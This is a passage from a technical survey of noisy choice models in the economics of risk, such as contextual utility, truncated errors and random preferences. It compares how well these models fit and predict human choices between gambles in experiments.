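One way to avoid the problem is to add the noise to the sure sum that a person finds as good as each gamble, instead of to the gamble's utility. In Apesteguia and Ballester's example, the chance of gambling would then be 21 per cent at r = 0.32 and 13 per cent at r = 2, so it falls as risk aversion rises, as it should. They prove that this always works when one option is a sure sum and everyone has the same noise. It can fail when both options are risky. If two gambles have the same lowest payment, extremely cautious people value both at close to that payment, so the difference between the two values again becomes close to zero.

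Apesteguia and Ballester also show that if people value a gamble at its mean minus r times its variance, reversals cannot arise given equal noise. But this formula can violate dominance even without noise. An even chance of $10 or nothing has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so a person with r = 0.3 would value it at −2.5 and would rather have nothing.

Sung and Wincelberg keep expected utility but replace CARA and CRRA. They show that reversals are unavoidable if and only if the ratio of the less risk-averse person's u″(x) to the more risk-averse person's is unbounded, where the second derivative u″ measures how sharply utility bends. For Anne and Bob, this ratio grows with the square root of the amount of money. It is bounded in the families they recommend.

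One is equicautious HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) utility. Its simplest member is u(x) = ln(α + x), where α acts like a person's existing wealth, and people with a lower α are more risk-averse. In this case the ratio never exceeds one, so if everyone has the same noise, the more risk-averse person always chooses the safer gamble more often.

The other families mix two fixed utility functions:

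u(x) = a·f(x) + (1 − a)·g(x)

Here f is more risk-averse than g, and people differ only in the weight a on f. If f and g are both CARA functions, this is sum-ex utility, and if both are CRRA functions, it is sum-power utility. Suppose Anne's weight is a and Bob's is a smaller number b. Multiplying Anne's utility by (1 − b)/(1 − a) makes it equal to Bob's utility plus a positive multiple of f. Because f is risk-averse, the extra term can only add to the advantage of a safer gamble. So if Anne's precision is at least (1 − b)/(1 − a) times Bob's, she will choose the safer gamble in every such pair more often than he does.

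The remedy guarantees only that some levels of noise avoid reversals. If Anne is much noisier than Bob, she may still choose the riskier gamble more often, as one would expect. The analyst must also fix f and g in advance, or the corresponding parameter in the HARA family. Another drawback, which follows from the formulas, is that people's attitudes to risk converge as the stakes grow. In a sum-power family, everyone's relative risk aversion approaches that of the less cautious function. To use such a family, a researcher would have to give up any assumption that people differ as much over $1 million as over $100.

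### Contextual utility

Wilcox's own solution leaves the utility function alone and changes the noise. Contextual utility divides the difference in value by the range of utilities on offer:

P(x,y) = F(λ · (U(x) − U(y)) / (u(best) − u(worst)))

U is expected utility, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest sums that either gamble could pay. The idea comes from perception experiments in which people confused two musical tones more often after hearing a wider range of tones. Wilcox assumes that each pair of gambles sets its own range in the same way.

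In the example of the $21 gamble, high risk aversion shrinks the range of utilities as well as the differences, so dividing the differences by the range restores the right order. With a logit and λ = 5, the person with r = 0.32 takes the gamble 29 per cent of the time and the person with r = 2 only 2 per cent. Wilcox also estimated several models from choices in Hey and Orme's 1994 data over two sets of sums (£0, £10 and £20, and £0, £10 and £30), then used them to predict choices over £10, £20 and £30. Contextual utility predicted best.

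The guarantee covers only pairs of gambles over the same three sums. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with two gambles over $0, $5, $10, $15 and $20. The safer gamble has probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the riskier one has 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. With CRRA utility, the safer gamble's advantage in expected utility, as a fraction of the utility range from $0 to $20, is 0.0048 for a person with r = 0.5 but 0.0024 for a person with r = 0.9. The less risk-averse person will therefore choose the safer gamble more often.

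Contextual utility does not solve the problem of the extra penny either, because a penny is a tiny part of a $20 range. Wilcox again needs a separate tremble for such pairs. Under contextual utility, choices between gambles with different ranges may also violate strong stochastic transitivity, which every strong utility model satisfies.

The formula also lets very unlikely outcomes strongly influence choices. If both gambles gained a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, someone who cares only about expected value would find each worth about $1 more. But the range would grow to $1 million, and the person's choice would become almost a coin flip. People would more plausibly ignore such an unlikely prize when both gambles offer it.

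### Truncated errors

In his 2007 model, Blavatskyy limits how large an error can be. Each gamble has its own error, but the gamble's perceived value can never fall below the utility of its worst outcome or rise above the utility of its best. Sure sums have no error. In the version he fits to data, the errors follow a normal distribution cut off at these limits. Its spread increases with the range of utilities and shrinks to zero as one outcome becomes certain.

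This rules out the most blatant violations of dominance. Nobody in the model would choose a gamble between $20 and $40 over $40 for sure, which an ordinary Fechner model allows. It has much less effect on the choice between the two gambles that differ by a penny, because their limits are nearly the same and their errors are independent. People in the model still choose the worse one almost half the time.

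Truncation also means that errors no longer average zero. Someone who cares only about expected value would, without error, value a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $5. This person can undervalue the gamble by at most $5 but can overvalue it by up to $95. If Blavatskyy's noise parameter is 0.5, a value in the range of his estimates, the average perceived value is $10.78. For a 95 per cent chance of $100, the average is $89.22, which is below the expected value of $95. Risk-neutral people thus appear to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely. Other theories explain this familiar pattern by assuming that people distort probabilities.

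Under this explanation, the option a person chooses most often may not be the one they prefer. The person in this example prefers a sure $6 to the gamble worth $5. But the perceived value of the gamble exceeds $6 about 68 per cent of the time, so the person usually takes the gamble. The model therefore violates even weak utility. An analyst who assumed that people choose what they prefer more than half the time would get this person's preference wrong, and would become more confident in the wrong answer as the question was repeated.

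Blavatskyy assumes that errors on different gambles are independent, as in the basic Fechner model. Butler and colleagues tested that assumption in the basic model with 138 students. Each student faced one gamble with either a 90 or a 65 per cent chance of £10 and another with a 25 per cent chance of £40. The students compared each gamble with sure sums from £4 to £10 and with 10 to 25 per cent chances of £60. If a gamble's value is noisy, its share of choices should fall only gradually as the alternative improves. If errors are independent, the gamble that is noisier against the sure sums should also be noisier against the chances of £60.

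The results contradicted this. The £40 gamble appeared noisier against sure sums, and the £10 gamble appeared noisier against chances of £60. So the noise seems to depend on how the two options compare, not just on each gamble separately. Contextual utility lets noise depend on the pair, but Butler and colleagues found it could not reproduce the pattern. A later model by Blavatskyy could, and so could a random preference model, in which people evaluate both gambles with the same randomly drawn attitude to risk.

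## Random preferences: a different ordering on each occasion

In a random preference model, people choose without error from a complete and coherent ordering of the options, but the ordering can change from one occasion to the next. Someone who takes a gamble in the morning and refuses it in the afternoon followed their preferences both times, but was more cautious in the afternoon.

Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, asked which choice probabilities could arise from random preferences. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963), in *Stochastic models of choice behavior*, developed the model for choices between gambles. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, brought it into the debate about experimental noise as a third approach, alongside Harless and Camerer's trembles and Orme and Hey's errors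 in comparison.

Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, describe the orderings as states of mind. A person may feel optimistic at one moment and dwell on the possible losses at the next, and each state has its own utility function. If the core theory is expected utility, the person always weights utilities by their probabilities, but the utilities themselves vary. Write qᵢ for the probability of state i and EUᵢ for expected utility in that state. Then

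P(x,y) = the sum of qᵢ over all states in which EUᵢ(x) > EUᵢ(y)

If attitudes vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

### Three states of mind

Suppose a man is cautious with probability 0.6, neutral with probability 0.3 and bold with probability 0.1. The table shows what three options are worth to him in each state, with x in thousands of dollars.

| State of mind | Probability | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $10,000 |
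|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, u(x) = √x | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 0.79 |
| Neutral, u(x) = x | 0.3 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Bold, u(x) = x^1.5 | 0.1 | 5.20 | 6.40 | 7.91 |

If he can have $3,000 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, he takes the gamble when he is neutral or bold, which has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the gamble is a 25 per cent chance of $10,000 instead, he takes it only when he is bold, which has probability 0.1. If he answers each question twice and draws a new state each time, he reverses his choice 48 per cent of the time on the first question and 18 per cent on the second. If one state lasted for the whole session, he would never reverse, and repeating the questions would not show how much his preferences vary.

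Only the ranking within each row matters, so multiplying a row by ten changes nothing. The units of utility, which cause problems in Fechner models, therefore have no effect here. The model also handles greater caution correctly when one option is a sure sum. The man accepts when bold any gamble he accepts when cautious, so moving probability from the bold state to the cautious one can never make him gamble more often.

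The model can also explain why people reverse their choices less often when one option is much better. If the chance of $4,000 rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the gamble is worth 1.90 to the man in his cautious state. He now prefers it in all three states and takes it every time.

### Dominated options

When one gamble dominates another, a person prefers the dominating gamble in every state of mind. A gamble's expected utility is the utility of the lowest possible sum plus, for each step up to the next sum, the rise in utility multiplied by the chance of winning at least that next sum. The dominating gamble has at least as high a chance at every step and a higher chance at some step. Since more money always means more utility, its expected utility is higher whatever the shape of the utility function.

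If two gambles differ only by a penny, people choose the worse one almost half the time in a basic Fechner model, but never in a random preference model based on expected utility.

Loomes and Sugden's 1998 data come much closer to the second prediction. Their 92 participants answered 40 ordinary problems twice and changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4 per cent. They also answered five problems with a dominated option twice, and chose that option in only 13 of 920 answers, so they reversed their choice in at most 13 of 460 cases, or 2.8 per cent. Differences in expected value were mostly smaller in the problems with a dominated option, so a basic Fechner model gives no reason to expect fewer reversals there.

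Even so, a single dominated choice refutes the pure random preference model. The model gives that choice a probability of zero, and multiplying the probabilities of independent choices then gives the whole data set a likelihood of zero. Researchers therefore usually add a tremble, a small probability ω that a person chooses at random. With ω at about 2.8 per cent, people would choose dominated options 1.4 per cent of the time, as they did in this experiment. Trembles of that size would by themselves cause a reversal rate of only about 2.8 per cent, so in this model most of the switching on ordinary problems comes from changes in preference.

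A small tremble cannot explain the systematic violations of dominance that Birnbaum and Bahra found in most people. In Loomes and Sugden's problems, dominance was fairly easy to notice, because the dominated option was usually 5 percentage points less likely to give the best payoff and 5 points more likely to give the worst. People may respect dominance mainly when they can see it.

### Pairs that expected utility ranks alike

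The model also makes an exact prediction about mixtures. Take any two gambles x and y, and mix each with a third gamble z, so that the chooser gets the original gamble with probability r and z otherwise. In any state of mind,

EU(x mixed with z) − EU(y mixed with z) = r(EU(x) − EU(y))

Since r is positive, the two differences have the same sign. Every state that favours x in the first pair therefore favours the mixture with x in the second, so the two choice probabilities are equal. The man in the example takes a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 with probability 0.4, as he did before both probabilities were divided by four. In a Fechner model, his choice probability would move towards one half because the difference in utility is smaller. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* points out that comparing the two choice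 frequencies is therefore a fair test of expected utility under random preferences but a biased one under Fechner noise.

This prediction assumes that the distribution of states is the same in both questions. If the offer of a sure sum made the man cautious more often, for example, his choice probabilities could differ. But an analyst who let the distribution change freely between questions could explain almost any choice frequencies.

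In *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved that, for menus with any finite number of gambles, choice probabilities come from a distribution over expected utility functions if and only if they meet four conditions. One is linearity, the rule about mixtures just derived. Another is monotonicity, meaning that adding gambles to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. A third, mixture continuity, is a technical condition that requires choice probabilities to change gradually as the proportions in a mixture change.

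The remaining condition, extremeness, means that people never choose a gamble that is a mixture of others on the menu. When the man is cautious, $3,000 for sure is worth 1.73 to him and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 1.60, so a coin toss between them is worth 1.67, halfway between the two. Its value is also halfway between theirs in his other states, so it is never the best of the three. The coin tosses that some of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects bought are therefore evidence against this model too.

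The model needs a further rule for exact ties. When the man is risk-neutral, $3,000 for sure and a 75 per cent chance of $4,000 are worth the same to him, so the model does not determine which he chooses. In their *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer let the chooser draw a second utility function to break the tie, and show that the resulting choices still meet all four conditions. If attitudes to risk vary continuously, ties generally have probability zero, so no such rule is needed. The supplement also argues that experimenters can test linearity, monotonicity and extremeness directly, unlike some earlier conditions that were mathematically equivalent but hard to interpret.

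### Noise that two gambles share

In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, the £40 gamble appeared noisier when compared with sure sums, and the £10 gamble appeared noisier when compared with chances of £60. The same three states of mind produce this pattern, so random preferences can also explain it. The table shows the sure sum, and the chance of £60, that the man would find just as good as each gamble.

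| State of mind | Sure sum as good as 25% of £40 | Sure sum as good as 65% of £10 | Chance of £60 as good as 25% of £40 | Chance of £60 as good as 65% of £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | £2.50 | £4.20 | 20.4% | 26.5% |
| Neutral | £10.00 | £6.50 | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Bold | £15.90 | £7.50 | 13.6% | 4.4% |

The value of the £40 gamble varies by more than £13 when measured in sure sums, and that of the £10 gamble by about £3. When measured in chances of £60, the value of the £40 gamble varies by about 7 percentage points and that of the £10 gamble by 22. The £40 gamble resembles a chance of £60, so when the man becomes bolder, both rise in value and the comparison between them barely changes. The £10 gamble is more like a sure sum, so its comparison with a chance of £60 changes more.

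A gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise has the value p(u(x) + ε(x)), where ε(x) is the noise. The noise depends only on the prize, so two gambles with the same prize share it. By contrast, the independent errors in a basic Fechner model do not cancel, however similar the gambles are.

Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment around this difference. For each of six gambles, they asked people six times to state the sure sum that was as good as the gamble, and another six times to state the chance of €120 that was as good. In a Fechner model, gambles whose sure sums vary more should broadly also have chances that vary more. In a random preference model where states differ only in their attitude to risk, this order should reverse for gambles like those in the table. They concluded that the usual Fechner assumptions were inappropriate for such experiments, but they also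 reported violations of transitivity that they could not attribute to either kind of noise.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Random preferences count as "random utility models" only in the wider of the term's two senses, because that sense allows the utilities a person draws for the options to depend on one another in any way.

With a finite number of options and no ties, drawing utilities at random gives the same choice probabilities as drawing an ordering at random. Any set of utilities puts the options in order, so the probability of an ordering is the probability of drawing utilities that produce it. Conversely, if we know the probability of each ordering of three options, we can draw an ordering and assign a utility of 3 to the best option, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst.

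In the narrow sense of "random utility", the errors are independent and identically distributed, which gives a Fechner model for choices between two options. The best-known example is the multinomial logit, the version of Luce's formula for menus of more than two options that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. According to *Probabilising the consumer*, researchers soon adopted it for many kinds of consumer choice, and its popularity may be why "random utility" often means only this type of model.

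Since the narrow sense is a special case of the wide one, even a logit model amounts to a distribution over orderings. It differs from random expected utility in which orderings a person can draw. With independent errors, a person can rank any gamble above any other, including one that dominates it. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* shows that if each gamble's expected utility has an independent error, the ordering drawn will violate the independence axiom with probability one. The orderings drawn in Gul and Pesendorfer's model always satisfy the axiom.

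### Menus with three or more options

With longer menus, researchers can test whether any distribution over orderings could produce the choices, without assuming expected utility. The simplest test is regularity, also called monotonicity. Random preferences must satisfy it because an ordering that ranks x first on a longer menu also ranks x first on any shorter menu drawn from it that still includes x.

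Regularity is a weaker condition than the rule in Luce's formula, which keeps the ratio between two options' shares fixed when another option is added. Suppose a diner picks fish two thirds of the time and steak one third. When the restaurant adds chicken, the diner picks it half the times they would have picked steak, and still picks fish two thirds of the time. The diner used to pick fish twice as often as steak and now picks it four times as often, which Luce's formula does not allow. A random preference model allows this change, but could not explain a rise in the share of fish above two thirds.

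With three options, regularity is the only requirement, but with four there are others. Suppose someone chooses x over y 60 per cent of the time, and x's share falls to 40 per cent when either z or w joins the menu. Then the orderings that rank z above x and x above y have a total probability of 20 per cent, as do those that rank w above x and x above y. If z and w both join, x can therefore lose at most 40 percentage points and must keep a share of at least 20 per cent. A share of 10 per cent would satisfy regularity but could not come from any distribution over orderings.

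Written out, this condition is

P(x from xy) − P(x from xyz) − P(x from xyw) + P(x from xyzw) ≥ 0

This inequality is one of the Block–Marschak conditions. Its left-hand side is the probability of drawing an ordering in which x beats y but loses to both z and w, so it cannot be negative. In general, the condition for an option x and a menu A takes x's choice probabilities on A and on every larger menu that contains A, adding those for menus with an even number of extra options and subtracting those for menus with an odd number. The total must not be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, for a finite set of options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all these conditions can be produced by some probability distribution over orderings.

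McFadden and Marcel Richter found an equivalent condition, the Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference. For any list of choices from any menus, the sum of their probabilities must not exceed the largest number of them that a single ordering could produce. The triangle inequality for choices between pairs is a special case. The axiom is necessary because the sum is the average number of listed choices that the orderings produce, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) proves in one short paragraph that the axiom is also sufficient.

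Even knowing the choice frequencies for every possible menu may not identify the distribution over orderings. Suppose one person draws the orderings w, x, y, z and x, w, z, y with equal probability, listing the best option first. Another person draws w, x, z, y and x, w, y, z with equal probability. From any menu, the first person chooses each option exactly as often as the second does. When they prefer w to x, the first person also prefers y to z, while the second prefers z to y, but choice frequencies cannot reveal this difference. The same ambiguity can arise whenever there are four or more options.

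### When noise shifts the average

*Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2016) shows that when people's preferences vary and they also make Fechner errors, the variation can push their choices in a particular direction as well as make them noisier, even if it is symmetric around a central point.

Their example is a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing, with the utility function u(x) = x^α. The person is risk-averse when α is below 1. Let α vary evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, so that its average is 0.9, and let the person choose by a logit with λ = 1. The results depend on which noise is present:

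| Noise | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| Only in α | 40% |
| Only in the comparison (α fixed at 0.9) | 43% |
| Both | 52% |

Bhatia and Loomes report 53 per cent for the last case, though direct calculation gives about 52. Either way, a person whose preferences favour the sure $5 on most occasions takes the gamble more than half the time.

The reason is that the utility difference is not symmetric around the central value of α. At α = 0.4, the sure sum is ahead by only 0.65, so comparison errors are frequent and the person still takes the gamble 34 per cent of the time. At α = 1.4, the gamble is ahead by 3.04, and the person takes it 95 per cent of the time. The bold states have more influence on the overall frequency because the person chooses more consistently in them than in the cautious states.

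The same combination can make people appear to distort probabilities. Bhatia and Loomes use a version of prospect theory in which people replace a probability p with the weight exp(−(−ln p)^γ). When γ is 1, the weight equals p. Suppose γ varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, utility equals money, and the person chooses between 10 cents for sure and a 1 per cent chance of $10. The gamble seems worth $1.17 when γ is 0.5, but its value can fall only to about zero when γ is 1.5, so on average the person leans towards the gamble. The effect reverses for a 99 per cent chance of $10 against $9.90 for sure, because a weight already close to one cannot rise much. An analyst would see risk-seeking for unlikely gains and caution for likely ones, the pattern that Blavatskyy explains by truncated errors, even though the person's central γ implies no distortion.

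Comparisons between people can mislead in the same way. Someone with α fixed at 0.9 takes the $10 gamble 43 per cent of the time, and someone whose α varies around 0.9 takes it 52 per cent of the time. A researcher who ignored the variation would conclude that the second person liked risk more, but the prices they put on the gamble would suggest the opposite. With no other noise, the first person would price it at $4.63 and the second at $4.40 on average, because the second person's price falls further when α is low than it rises when α is high.

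The size and direction of the shift in choices depend on the units of utility. In the example, raising α also makes all the utilities larger relative to the comparison noise. Under contextual utility, which removes this effect, a person with λ = 5 and α fixed at 0.9 would take the gamble 45.5 per cent of the time, and variation in α would lower the figure to 44.6 per cent.

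## Which model fits human choices between gambles

Trembles, Fechner noise and random preferences can all make people reverse their choices, so the reversal rate alone cannot show which model is right. Dominated options are more informative because the models predict different rates of choosing them. In Loomes and Sugden's 1998 experiment, students at the University of York reversed 18.4 per cent of their choices on ordinary pairs but chose a dominated gamble in only 13 of 920 answers.

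### Reversals and dominated choices

The first possibility is that a constant tremble caused all the reversals. Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.184 gives an error rate of about 10 per cent. At that rate, the students would have chosen about 94 dominated gambles, but they chose 13. Those 13 choices imply an error rate of 1.4 per cent, which would produce about 100 reversals on the ordinary pairs, compared with the 676 observed.

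Assuming that some students were more careless than others does not help. If half never erred and half erred 25 per cent of the time, the reversal rate would be about right, at 18.75 per cent, but the average error rate would be 12.5 per cent and the expected number of dominated choices would rise to 115. In general, a mixed group reverses less often than a uniform group with the same average error rate, so it needs a higher average error rate to reverse as often.

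Indifference could reconcile the constant tremble model with the data only if it were very common. With an error rate of 1.4 per cent, students would have to be exactly indifferent in about a third of the ordinary cases. According to Wilcox, Orme and Hey's subjects, who could report indifference, did so in only about 2.7 per cent of their answers. Birnbaum's version of the model fits more easily because it can assign a separate, low error rate to questions with a dominated option.

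A 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee also provides evidence against a constant tremble. Stott's *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (2006) reproduces one participant's decisions to accept or refuse a bet with a 33 per cent chance of winning a prize and otherwise a loss of 5 cents. The participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, the share of acceptances rose smoothly. A constant tremble large enough to explain the mixed answers in the middle should also have produced some mistakes at the two ends.

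Fechner models fit that participant's choices well, but they predict too many dominated choices for the York students. The models' predictions depend on each person's utilities and precision, which Wilcox estimated from Orme and Hey's experiment. If the utility of nothing is zero and that of £10 is one, the typical person in those estimates has a utility of 1.28 for £20 and a precision λ of about 30. When one gamble over £0, £10 and £20 is 5 percentage points less likely than another to pay £20 and 5 points more likely to pay nothing, its expected utility is lower by 0.05 × 1.28 = 0.064, and the logit formula gives it a 13 per cent chance of being chosen. At that rate, the students would have made about 120 dominated choices in 920 answers, but they made only 13. The calculation is rough because it uses one group's estimates to predict another group's behaviour, but the gap is wide. Loomes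 and Sugden also concluded that the Fechner model predicts too many violations of dominance.

Pure random preferences predict that people never choose dominated options, which is closer but still wrong. Adding a tremble of about 2.8 per cent fixes this, as the previous section explained. Wilcox's estimates give some independent support for a tremble of roughly that size. The estimated tremble in Orme and Hey's experiment, which had no dominated options, was 4.5 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

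People may first check whether one gamble dominates the other, and compare values, with error, only when they find no dominance. A Fechner model with that extra step would also predict few dominated choices, so the dominance results are not enough to establish the random preference model. Telling the two accounts apart requires data on pairs in which neither gamble dominates.

There, Loomes and Sugden found regularities that none of the three models can explain when combined with expected utility. One was a bottom-edge effect, which appeared in pairs where the safer gamble offers no chance of the best prize. Economists plot gambles over three possible prizes in a triangle, and gambles without the best prize lie along its bottom edge. Another was that people chose the safer gamble more often when they faced the same pairs a second time. In their basic form, all three models give a pair the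 same choice probability both times, so switches to the safer gamble should be as common as switches away from it.

### Fitting all the York answers

In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) used likelihoods to compare combinations of the three noise models, each with two core theories, expected utility and rank-dependent utility. Their subjects were two samples of 46 people who each answered 90 problems. The analysis let tastes vary from person to person, to avoid mistaking differences between people for noise. Random preferences with a tremble fit best, with rank-dependent utility as the core theory.

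Rank-dependent utility lets people distort probabilities. For a gamble over three sums, write P₂ for the chance of winning at least the middle sum and P₃ for the chance of winning the best. The gamble's value is

V = u(worst) + w(P₂)(u(middle) − u(worst)) + w(P₃)(u(best) − u(middle))

where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If w(0.1) is 0.2, the person treats a 10 per cent chance of the best sum as if it were 20 per cent.

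Stott credits Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden with a probability weighting function, w, that is a straight line except for jumps at its ends. With this function, going from no chance of the best prize to a small chance can matter more than an equal increase from, say, 30 per cent. The theory can therefore treat pairs on the bottom edge differently from the rest, which expected utility cannot do.

It is fairly easy to fit random preferences when everyone chooses among the same three sums. Only one feature of the utility function then affects choices:

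v = (u(best) − u(middle)) / (u(middle) − u(worst))

A v of 1 means that the second step up is worth as much to a person as the first, and a lower v means more caution when the sums are equally spaced. Under expected utility, someone choosing between £10 for sure and a 60 per cent chance of £20 takes the sure sum if v is below 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Every pair has such a threshold, so the analyst needs to estimate only how v varies from one choice to the next. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden assumed that v is lognormally distributed, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. If the median of v is 0.8 and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5, the person takes the sure £10 about 36 per cent of the time. If the chance of £20 rises to 80 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the person takes the sure £10 about 1 per cent of the time.

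As the subjects worked through the problems, they trembled less often and their choices came closer to expected utility. When subjects answer each question only once, part of the departure from expected utility may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the task. That would not be noise as any of the three models defines it, because all three assume that choice probabilities stay constant.

Each participant in the York experiment saw gambles built from only one set of three sums. Wilcox points out that this makes contextual utility, which divides each difference in value by the range of utilities on offer, indistinguishable from an ordinary Fechner model in which people differ in precision. So the York answers could not show whether random preferences would also beat contextual utility, an improved Fechner model.

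### A different experiment and a different order

Orme and Hey's 80 subjects chose among four sets of sums, and researchers have fitted many models to their answers. The results don't fully match those from York.

Carbone (1997), in *Investigation of Stochastic Preference Theory Using Experimental Data*, found that a constant error rate did not fit particularly well, while Fechner noise and random preferences did considerably better. Carbone could not say which of these two was better, but suggested ways to test between them. In the later comparison by Carbone and Hey, however, described in the section on trembles, constant errors generally did better than Fechner noise.

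Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of core theory. With expected utility, Fechner noise fitted better than a constant error rate for 46 of the 80 people, using their answers from both occasions. With a version of rank-dependent utility, the constant rate fitted better for 48. A constant rate gains from a flexible theory because the best-fitting preferences are those that leave the fewest answers unexplained, whether each unexplained answer was a small mistake or a large one. Adjusting the probability weights to explain a few more answers therefore directly improves the fit.

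Carbone and Hey then checked whether each person's nine fits with one kind of noise ranked reliably above the nine with the other. On the combined answers, Fechner noise ranked reliably higher for 32 people and the constant rate for 21, with no clear winner for the other 27. The constant rate clearly suited 23 people on the first occasion but only 10 on the second. People may have trembled less with practice, as the York subjects did, but Carbone and Hey did not test that explanation. Their search procedure was not certain to find the best fit for the constant rate, so they may have understated its performance.

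Stott tested a broader range of core theories in a new experiment with 90 pairs of gambles, combining eight value functions, eight ways of weighting probabilities and four noise models into 256 versions of prospect theory. The noise models were a constant error, a probit, a logit and Luce's formula applied to the ratio of the gambles' values. The best version used the logit, though the ratio rule also performed well in some combinations. How well each component did depended on the others, so a noise model that fits best with one value function may fit worse than its rivals with another. Stott did not test random preferences, so the result ranks the logit only against other models that add noise to fixed preferences.

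### Predicting choices over new sums

Wilcox also compared the models' predictions, because a model can fit old choices well by adapting to their quirks. In the test mentioned earlier, the models had to predict choices over £10, £20 and £30 from choices over two sets of sums that included £0. Orme and Hey had used the same probabilities for every set, so any failure must come from how a model extends from one set of sums to another.

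This was a hard test because people's choices differed so much between the sets. They took the safer gamble 76 per cent of the time in the first two sets but only 38 per cent of the time in the third, when they were guaranteed at least £10.

The table gives the logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to the observed choices, so a number closer to zero is better. The fit columns cover all three sets of sums, and the prediction columns cover only the third. A model that gave every choice a probability of one half would score −8,318 for fit and −2,773 for prediction.

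| Noise model | Fit, expected utility | Fit, rank-dependent | Prediction, expected utility | Prediction, rank-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −5,190 | −2,303 | −2,281 |
| Fechner (logit) | −5,311 | −5,208 | −2,409 | −2,395 |
| Random preferences | −5,348 | −5,218 | −2,357 | −2,336 |
| Strict utility (ratio version) | −5,449 | −5,306 | −2,373 | −2,450 |

All the models include a small tremble. Contextual utility has the best score in every column. Its lead in prediction is reliable against every other model, but its lead in fit is mostly too small to be reliable. Random preferences fit slightly worse than the ordinary logit but predict somewhat better. The difference in prediction is close to the usual threshold of statistical significance with either core theory, while the difference in fit is close to it only with expected utility.

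The ratio version of strict utility fits clearly worse than the other models, although Stott had found that a ratio rule performed well. The two studies used different core theories and different gambles. A ratio rule is also especially sensitive to the choice of utility function, because adding a constant to every utility changes all the ratios.

Wilcox was surprised that the relative importance of the core theory and the noise model changed between fitting and prediction. Leaving aside strict utility, moving from expected to rank-dependent utility improved the fit by 104 to 130 points, while changing the noise model never improved it by more than 51. In prediction, the better core theory added at most 21 points, while the better noise model added up to 113. Wilcox reached the same conclusion in a broader comparison published in 2008, which suggests that the noise model may matter far more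 for prediction than the choice between expected and rank-dependent utility.

These gains look smaller per choice. With rank-dependent utility, the logit gave people's choices in the third set an average probability of 55.0 per cent, and contextual utility gave them 56.5 per cent (both are geometric averages, and guessing would score 50). Contextual utility did best of the four models, but all four predicted choices involving the new sums poorly.

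Wilcox tested how well the models predicted choices when the sums changed, which is what contextual utility is a theory of. If Wilcox had tested predictions of new choices over the same sums, contextual utility and the ordinary Fechner model would have been much harder to distinguish.

A later experiment gives stronger evidence for this result. Wilcox (2015) compared the simple logit with three models in which the amount of noise depends on the pair of gambles: contextual utility, the Blavatskyy–Fishburn model and decision field theory. In decision field theory, people mentally sample the possible outcomes, guided partly by their probabilities, and the sampling produces the noise. All three models predicted choices better than the logit, whether Wilcox estimated the utilities freely or assumed a particular formula for them. The comparison did not include random preferences.

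The 2024 work on comparison complexity described in the first section is also evidence against the simple logit. It found that people choose less consistently when gambles are more dissimilar, which the simple logit cannot explain because it depends only on the difference in value. Random preferences can explain this, since a change in someone's attitude to risk is more likely to reverse the ranking of two very different gambles than of two similar ones.

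Random preference models are harder to apply when the sums vary. The distribution of utilities chosen for one set of sums determines how v varies for that set and also constrains v for every overlapping set. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden could choose a lognormal distribution freely because each person saw a single set. For Orme and Hey's data, Wilcox found a workable family of distributions for three of the four sets and had to drop the choices over £0, £20 and £30, a quarter of the data. Simulation could avoid this problem. But the constraint is also scientifically useful, because a model that must use the same utilities everywhere is easier to refute.

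### Whether expected utility plus noise is enough

Orme and Hey had fitted each person's answers separately, and for many people none of the more general theories did better than expected utility. In *Experimental investigations of errors in decision making under risk* (1995, reprinted 2018), Hey surveyed earlier researchers' assumptions about errors and looked for better ones. Hey conjectured around this time that expected utility might explain the experimental evidence after all, and more simply than its rivals, if the noise was specified properly.

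Wilcox's figures contradict the conjecture on fit. Expected utility with its best noise model fits worse (−5,297) than rank-dependent utility with an ordinary logit (−5,208), which uses only three extra parameters for the whole population. No noise model in the comparison made up for expected utility's lack of probability weights.

This need not contradict what Orme and Hey found. With contextual utility, probability weights improve the fit by 107 points, or about 1.3 for each of the 80 people. In a standard test on one person's answers, an extra parameter must improve the fit by about 1.9 points to justify including it. An average person's answers would therefore not be enough to reject expected utility, even though all 80 people's answers together are overwhelming evidence against it.

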